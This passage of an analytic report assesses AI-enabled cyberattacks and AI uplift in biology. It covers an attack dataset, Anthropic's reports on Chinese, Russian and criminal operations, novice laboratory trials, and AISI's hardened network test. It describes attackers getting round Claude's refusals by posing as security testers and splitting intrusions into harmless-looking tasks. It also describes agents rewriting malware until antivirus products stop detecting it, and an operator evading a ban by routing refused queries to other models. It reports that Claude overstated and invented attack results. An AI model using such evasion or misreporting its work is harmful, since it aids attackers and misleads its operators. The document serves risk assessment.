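| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI carried out attack work in 92 reports, running on its own in 25 and partly autonomously in 67. In the other 197, it only assisted a human, for example by writing a phishing email.

Each report also has a grade for the evidence that the attacker used AI:

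- *Confirmed* (146 reports) means that the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts.
- *Strong* (110 reports) means that a credible security company or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks as if a model wrote it.
- *Suspected* (33 reports) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

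A high grade does not mean the attack did much damage or that one person was responsible. Only 57 of the reports come from two or more independent publishers, while 201 depend on one and 31 are known only through another incident database. Miessler says the dataset has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong.

The yearly totals count only the attacks that people noticed and published. Suppose there were 1,000 such attacks in both 2025 and 2026, and investigators wrote up 8% of them in the first year and 17.7% in the second. The dataset would then show a rise from 80 to 177, although the number of attacks had stayed the same. Some of the growth may well come from increased attention, because security companies now search for exposed agents and model developers publish regular reports on misuse. Developers could help by publishing totals, but Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic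 caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for the misuse the company detects.

The totals can also understate the problem. Each entry is one operation, so a campaign against a hundred companies counts the same as a single fake phone call. Careful attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no records with a developer, so they may never be counted.

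The share of reported attacks in which AI did the work rose from none of 27 to 79 of 177 in two years. This is somewhat better evidence than the rise in the total, because extra attention alone would also increase reports of other attacks. The share could still be biased, since an autonomous attack makes a better story than a phishing email. But the change is large, and the recovered logs confirm that agents can do this work. The dataset therefore supports the view that AI-run attacks have become much more common, though it does not show how many there are.

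### How far the damage falls short

None of the four main cases has a published damage total, and none of the accounts mentions a death. The average loss per victim needed to reach the billion-dollar threshold gives a rough sense of how far each case was from it.

| Campaign | Known victims | Average loss needed to reach $1 billion | What is known about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 | $59 million | Demands of about $75,000 to $500,000 |
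| Addis Ababa, 2026 | At least 14 | $71 million | No confirmed profit |
| Political records, 2026 | At least 14 | $71 million | Personal data stolen and published |
| Cairn, 2026 | More than 100 | $10 million | Two named victims reported little or no damage; a third was still investigating |

If the extortionist's 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Repairs and lawsuits can cost more than a ransom, but they would have to cost far more to reach the threshold. Break-ins at a hundred unrelated companies might also count as a hundred separate incidents under the American statutes. The Cairn campaign comes closer than most to the conduct the statutes describe, because its agents worked for hours with hardly any human oversight.

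Anthropic's own economic argument may explain why the losses have stayed small. Agents reduce the cost of an attack but leave the possible gain from each victim about the same. Criminals can therefore profit from targets that used to be too poor or too much trouble to attack. This would lead to many more crimes of ordinary size, and the total could be very large even if no single crime were a catastrophe.

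The attackers' motives also limited the damage. The extortionist threatened to publish data instead of locking the victims' computers, so hospitals and emergency services could presumably keep working. The user of Cairn seems to have wanted the shops to keep taking payments. Someone with the same access who was intent on destruction could have done far more harm to each victim. Four victims with losses like Maersk's from NotPetya, up to $300 million, would pass the threshold.

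A lone hacker would need to reach victims of that size and break systems their business depends on, and none of these four did. The closest case to a short cut is the hacktivist's break-in at the campaign platform, a single supplier that held data on about 140,000 people, but the hacker only copied the data. The four campaigns provide no evidence that a beginner with agents could take over a supplier that installs software on its customers' computers and keep the access long enough to use it.

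## States and criminal groups with the same AI tools

In 2025 and 2026, intelligence services and criminal groups had the same access as lone hackers to Claude Code and free programs for directing AI agents. Comparing these users gives some idea of what an organisation still adds when everyone has similar AI.

### A suspected Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its own service. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

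The operators first had to get round Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They told it they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and their software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Copies of Claude then worked on several targets at once, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, partly because the system made several requests a second at busy times, which nobody could do by hand.

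People made the riskiest decisions, including which targets to choose, when to move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The 80 to 90% therefore measures labour, and a brief human decision, such as which ministry to target, may affect the outcome more than hours of scanning.

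Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It supplied passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors are a bigger obstacle for a beginner, who may not be able to tell a real result from a false one.

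### Doubts about the Chinese campaign

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have broken into their systems. Murray also suggested that the low success rate might be explained by information Claude had made up.

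The researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Both companies had a commercial interest in the argument, since Meta had released open-weight models and Anthropic recommended its own closed ones for defence.

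The technical objection was that agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input, and that automated attacks were little better than decades-old hacking tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes this view to several independent researchers. The objection now looks weak, because within a year researchers outside Anthropic had read the logs of the beginner in Addis Ababa and watched Cairn's agents work for hours on a single company.

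The attribution to China is harder to assess. Anthropic expressed high confidence in it but did not explain why, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking. Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, partly addressed the complaint about missing evidence by listing indicators for several operations.

### Russian espionage and drone makers

Anthropic links one of those operations, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. It says that one of the operators is a Russian speaker who uses the name JackPoterz, and that the operation's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage.

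The operators planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, military bodies and think tanks, but the operators were particularly interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system. They then spent several days working out how the system was built and where its parts came from.

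They also looked for indirect ways to reach particular people. They broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and offered malicious software to guests through those networks. They combined stolen hotel records with data from the guests' devices, which let them focus on Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

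The most important use of AI was probably to avoid detection. Security products recognise many malicious programs by features that researchers have seen before, so attackers used to have to rebuild their tools after each new detection. GTG-20006's agents monitored security products and kept changing any program that one of them recognised until none did. People still chose each target but otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

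Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) also describes the attacks through hotel networks and attributes them to a part of Midnight Blizzard. This makes the operation more credible than GTG-1002, but the two attributions are not fully independent, because Anthropic based its attribution partly on public reporting. The account of what AI did comes from Anthropic.

Nobody has estimated the cost of these thefts. Secrets about drones could help Russia kill people in Ukraine, but it would be very difficult to trace fifty deaths to one stolen file. Spies also usually want the victim to keep working and notice nothing, so espionage rarely causes the kind of disruption that made NotPetya so expensive.

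### Criminals who went through suppliers

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to publish it. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of accounts whose users it suspects of being affiliates. Each cluster seemed to have its own tools, but all followed much the same path from stolen passwords to extortion.

One affiliate appeared to specialise in attacking suppliers. It broke into a company that provides software over the Internet and took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 corporate systems, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate attack, someone using Claude took data from thousands of a software supplier's customers.

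Affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held information on tens of millions of passengers. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

An attack through a supplier can reach more victims, so each has to lose less for the total to reach a billion dollars. The lone extortionist of 2025 would have needed to cost 17 victims an average of $59 million each. With 200 victims the average falls to $5 million, and with 2,000 to $500,000. Losses of half a million dollars are not unusual in a serious data breach, so the second supplier attack could conceivably have passed the financial threshold, if it counted as one incident. But Anthropic gives no total for the losses, and many of the victims may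 have lost little of value.

The affiliates took data through these suppliers. Unlike the attackers behind NotPetya, they did not send destructive software to the suppliers' customers, as far as Anthropic reports. The closest any affiliate came to physical disruption was at an energy company, where the attackers said they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

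Anthropic says another Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the actor stole working access codes for several companies' models from an AI vendor and used them for further attacks at the vendor's expense.

### Two undergraduates in an espionage operation

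The operation that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 is hard to classify. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university there. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin.

The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took student data from an education technology company and showed that it could change a retailer's live systems. It also obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

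The operators' search for unknown software flaws was more unusual. Such flaws, called zero-days, are valuable because the software's maker has had no chance to fix them. The group's agents examined security software and network devices around the clock, wrote code to exploit possible weaknesses, and tested it on copies in a private laboratory. One of these programs produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Agents can exaggerate their findings, but the operators confirmed several flaws in a major security product in their laboratory.

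CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes the search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic's own account describes them as members of a team of unstated size. The case therefore shows that students can take part in such an operation, but not that two of them could run it alone.

The evidence fits several explanations of who they were working for. Thirteen agents collected public material, including American military documents, on a schedule, and the topics matched the priorities of state intelligence. That suggests a government customer, or someone hoping to find one. But the hands-on break-ins were all at organisations inside China. An intelligence service that spies abroad would have little obvious reason to rob companies in its own country, whereas students might do it for practice, money or a reputation.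 A contractor might collect intelligence for one customer while stockpiling security flaws to sell to others.

One person could also fit all three descriptions. A student may take an internship, work on a private project, and later do similar work for a company with government clients, using the same skills and software throughout. To tell these roles apart, an investigator would need to know who gave the orders, who paid and who received the results. The person's conversations with Claude may contain none of this. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but does not say that the Chinese government directed it.

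### What the organisations added

The state operations differed from most of the lone hackers in how they chose targets. The user of Cairn broke into whichever websites the agents could open. GTG-20006 wanted information about the war in Ukraine and was willing to go through hotels to get it. Motive explains part of this difference, since the lone hacktivist also chose victims for political reasons. But deciding which drone component or official is worth weeks of effort takes more specialised knowledge than choosing a political party, and an intelligence service can ask its military for that knowledge.

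States also attack targets that offer no profit. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames hostile states for 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In December 2025, an attack on Poland's energy grid could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. The attack is evidence about what motivates states, but it doesn't show how they use AI.

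The organisations were also better at keeping what they had gained. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, so the operation could continue without the people who had started it. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions. A lone hacker can have an agent keep similar notes, and the hacktivist tampered with backups to get back in. But a lone hacker's operation still stops if that person falls ill, gets a job or loses interest.

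AI can sort and summarise stolen material, but the material is worth more to someone who has a use for it. The beginner in Addis Ababa had no confirmed income from the material he stole. But one French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop for stolen payment card records, and searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed access codes that could lead to more victims. A Russian intelligence service presumably has analysts to read diplomats' email and engineers who can learn from a drone's design.

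The Cairn campaign suggests that attacking many victims at once no longer requires an organisation. GTG-10007 did several kinds of work at the same time, with some agents looking for software flaws while others scouted foreign governments, developed malicious programs or gathered public documents. One person might be able to start all of this work, but would have trouble judging results from so many fields. More agents would produce more output for that person to check.

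AI affects protection from arrest less than any other advantage. Anthropic can ban JackPoterz's accounts and inform the authorities, but if the operators work for the Russian state and stay in Russia, they are probably in little more danger of arrest than the officers indicted over NotPetya. ShinyHunters' affiliates have no known protector, and some were careless. One left a server's address and several access codes exposed, much as the lone hackers did.

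### One company's view of its users

Anthropic argues that AI has given states and smaller groups access to the same advanced capabilities, so the main difference between them is now intent. Its evidence is seriously limited because the company can see how people use Claude, but usually not what else they have. Two attackers with the same subscription will look similar in its records, even if one also has a secret stock of software flaws, agents inside the target organisation and its own AI model.

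A state that runs its own model, or an open-weight model on its own computers, would not appear in these records. The state hackers Anthropic catches may therefore be the less careful ones, or those who accept exposure in order to work quickly.

The cases also don't show what anyone could do with the strongest models. All the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against hacking.

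### Who gains most from AI

The NCSC has access to wider evidence, including British intelligence and the 1,831 reports of cyberattacks it received in the year to August 2026. In 2024 it sorted attackers into three levels of ability, with the most capable states at the top, organised criminal groups and other capable states in the middle, and hacktivists and opportunistic criminals at the bottom. In May 2025 it judged that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations by 2027, and that most other attackers would adapt commercial or open-source models.

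The agency's annual review of November 2026 still ranks states as the top threat. According to Constantin, the NCSC thinks China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and that it highly likely intends to do so. The NCSC also considers it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier. If a tool doubles what everyone can do, a service with a thousand skilled hackers gains a thousand times as much in absolute terms as one equally skilled hacker working alone.

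So far, AI seems mostly to have increased the number of attacks by ordinary attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said such attacks had become cheaper largely because of free hacking programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It also said that the weaknesses were all familiar and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This is compatible with the evidence from Addis Ababa, because a beginner is much less skilled than a typical attacker and can gain an ability that others already had.

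Three weeks earlier, British officials had reported a surge in newly discovered software flaws but said experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. A state can benefit from this advantage too. When the British government used AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks, it found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical.

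The NCSC says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but that attackers are highly likely to work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Criminals could then carry out more attacks that stop a business from operating. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million (roughly $260 million) from an attack in 2025. Four attacks of that size would cost about a billion dollars, and one attack on a supplier that several such companies depend on might cost as much.

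## The laboratory trial of novices helped by AI

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that people can rarely learn laboratory work from written instructions alone. To test whether AI models change this, researchers gave 153 beginners access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to find out whether AI helps novices with the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers could not ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so the participants did five harmless tasks that stood in for the real work. The three core tasks were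 growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. The trial therefore tested how much the models could help, not whether safeguards would have blocked that help.

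Four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But half came from biological subjects, so many probably knew some of the theory. About a third came from other technical fields, and most of the rest from the humanities.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could not ask an expert, message anyone or study at home. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

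Only nine people completed all three core tasks. Four of them had AI (5.2% of the group) and five had only the internet (6.6%).

### What so few successes can rule out

Dividing the AI group's success rate by the internet group's gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. With nine successes across both groups, chance could easily have produced a difference that small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices would succeed without AI, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%.

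The result is therefore good evidence against a tenfold or even a fivefold gain for these people, tasks and models, but it can't distinguish between no effect and a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

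Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would be worrying, then testing whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold gain. The Active Site interval is entirely below five, which is reassuring if five is the right limit. But a doubling would also matter if many people were trying.

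The individual tasks are slightly more informative because more people completed them. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five. Among the core tasks, the gap was largest for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison leaves out everyone who gave up. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier.

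Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. Active Site writes in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair if "large" means several times the success rate.

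Most specialists had expected AI to help novices more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both were too high, and the gap between them was too large.

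Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, so they may have missed some of the available help. But people who used AI more, or sent it more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

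### Where the advice went wrong

Some people thought the trial confirmed how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, gives the second view some support.

They went back to the DNA task, the only one of the five in which the AI group did not have the higher success rate. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. This step can be done entirely on a computer, so a model ought to be good at it. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie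 in the practical work.

But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong pieces. Four more had the right pieces but an unsuitable method, which left 29 people with a plan that could have worked.

| People with AI who requested materials | Original coding | Reanalysis |
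|---|---|---|
| Had an apparently workable plan | 56 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out. The models often gave them bad advice and responded poorly to badly worded questions, which novices are likely to ask. Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness were therefore due to poor information, which better models could correct.

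Nobody knows how many of those 31 people would have succeeded with a good plan. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the other 29, about 13 more would have completed the task, for a total of 25 instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised the right plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Practical skill was still a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan.

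Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. In their main example, the older model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, and the newer one gets both right. They conclude that a future trial might find more uplift.

However, this evidence is only about the advice, and nobody has yet tested the better advice in a laboratory. A novice would still have to give the model the right information, trust the answer and carry it out. Rodriguez and colleagues also picked a step where they expected models to be especially useful, so the improvement may be smaller at other steps. Recounting the AI group doesn't produce a new estimate of uplift either, because people with only the internet may have chosen the wrong DNA just as often. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

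### Much larger gains at a computer

AI helped novices far more in a study that involved no practical work, which found the fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned in the first section. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. (This Zhang, from the AI company Scale AI, is not the Zhang who compared companies' safety frameworks.) Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and usually did one longer coding task each.

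Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. That is an increase by a factor of about 3.4; the published figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even with AI, the novices got most answers wrong, but the questions were hard for specialists too. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, while experts without AI, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

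Both studies used mostly the same generation of models, so progress in AI can't explain why the gains differed so much. The most likely explanation is that they tested different kinds of work. A novice at a computer can pass on the model's answer, but a novice in a laboratory can't take that short cut. On the computer tasks, the models alone often did better than the people using them. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%.

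Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a written test. When Zhang and colleagues' participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks of work, and a novice might not be able to tell whether the plan was bad or a good plan was badly carried out.

Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting round the models' safeguards. This finding applies to models from mid-2025, and some developers have since added stronger filters.

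### No laboratory result for 2026 models

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a completed laboratory trial with that year's models. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained why such results come late. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The author thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such studies, more than a lack of money, and recommends a new trial about every six months.

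The AI developer Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before releasing its Beam model, it ran only a small paper-based trial, in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus with help from Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But it also says the sample was small and included an outlier, and such data can hardly show that an effect is absent.

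Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is still weaker at guiding experiments than at answering questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. However, a novice who doesn't know what to try next wouldn't know which hint to give. The test had only 20 problems, all from drug discovery and genomics, where deciding what to do next may be harder than in a well-known procedure.

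Working scientists report a similar gap. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### How hard is it to learn laboratory skills?

Researchers disagree about how much a novice's lack of practical skill reduces the risk. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that lack of skill is often a bigger barrier for an untrained person than lack of knowledge. It compared two groups of staff with no laboratory experience, one with an AI model and one with only the internet. Hong and colleagues note that earlier studies like this one had ten or fewer participants or were very short,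 so they provide little evidence of how large the barrier is.

Some of SecureBio's scientists think people exaggerate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They think learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years, and they accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier. But they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

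American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living organisms. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret, because students have teachers, classmates and properly supplied laboratories.

The Active Site trial supports both sides in part. Its designers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway, so Jia and colleagues seem to be right that a novice can pick up some skills quickly without a teacher. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so the fact that a novice can learn one skill in a few weeks does not mean they can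 learn a whole series.

The most important claim in SecureBio's argument, that a dangerous result needs only basic skills, is also the hardest to test. Nobody can ethically run the real procedure with volunteers, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on safe substitute tasks does not always predict performance on the real one. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) complains in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* that people in biosecurity often turn to imagined scenarios when they have no evidence for their claims. She was not replying to SecureBio, which does offer evidence about how people learn, but her complaint partly applies to the step from learning ordinary techniques to making a weapon.

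SecureBio also took part in the computer study and the reanalysis of the trial. Three of the main reasons to worry about novices therefore come from overlapping groups of researchers. This makes them less independent than three separate publications might suggest, though not necessarily wrong.

### Five cases of trained scientists

People who already have laboratory skills are also using AI. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed no company had publicly shared such evidence before. It does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

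In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more harmful, which was intended for a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for questions Claude would refuse.

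Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, a user had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

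The last two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly with the stated aim of finding medicines. Anthropic's filter hardly interfered, because the company had designed it mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic now thinks a filter cannot reliably detect users' intentions in such technical work, and wants to reserve the most advanced help with biology for users it has vetted.

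In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says it is impossible to tell from the cases whether the research had any connection with a weapons programme. The pathogens are current threats to public health, and armies study disease to protect their own troops. Scientists may also evade a company's restrictions because they want the best tools for their careers. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it considers hostile state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

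The cases are weak evidence about lone actors, since these researchers had institutions behind them. They are more relevant to absolute uplift, because a trained scientist can use a good suggestion immediately. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. A trial with novices cannot settle whether the current models could help such a user. The METR post calls for researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts, though it predicts that these will be considerably harder to run.

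### A programmer with no biology training

The 47 programmers in the computer study are the closest match to a technically educated person who knows no biology. On one coding task, those with AI scored 78% on average, compared with 17% for those without. AI made no clear difference on a long virology problem, where the scores were 53% and 58%. Everyone in that test had received the key scientific paper, so AI may have had less to add once people had the right source. Missing instructions and refusals by the models also make the virology result less reliable.

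There are no comparable figures for programmers in a laboratory. About 49 of Active Site's participants came from technical fields outside biology, but Hong and colleagues did not report this group's results separately. They found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but that was the only task they analysed this way, and hardly anyone in the trial had much experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

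A programmer may be better than most novices at steps like choosing DNA, where many of Active Site's participants went wrong. But newer models are improving at those steps, so this advantage will probably shrink. The programmer would still need practical skill, a laboratory and materials.

The trial's 5% success rate with AI is not the chance that a programmer could carry out a biological attack. The trial was easier than an attack in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to join them into one project. It was harder in other ways, because an attacker could work longer hours, continue for more than eight weeks and look for human help. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 multiplied a typical novice's chance of completing such laboratory tasks several times over. There is good reason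 to expect better advice from the models of late 2026, but no one has measured what a programmer could do with it at a laboratory bench.

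## The strongest hacking models and who may use them

Most of the hackers described so far used ordinary commercial models against known weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried stronger models on a better-protected target. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two OpenAI models working without human help took over a simulated company network in every run they completed.

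### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for the model to find.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company network with separate sections for office work, administration and research. Its defences included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. A model started on a computer connected to the network but had no password for the company's systems. It was told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

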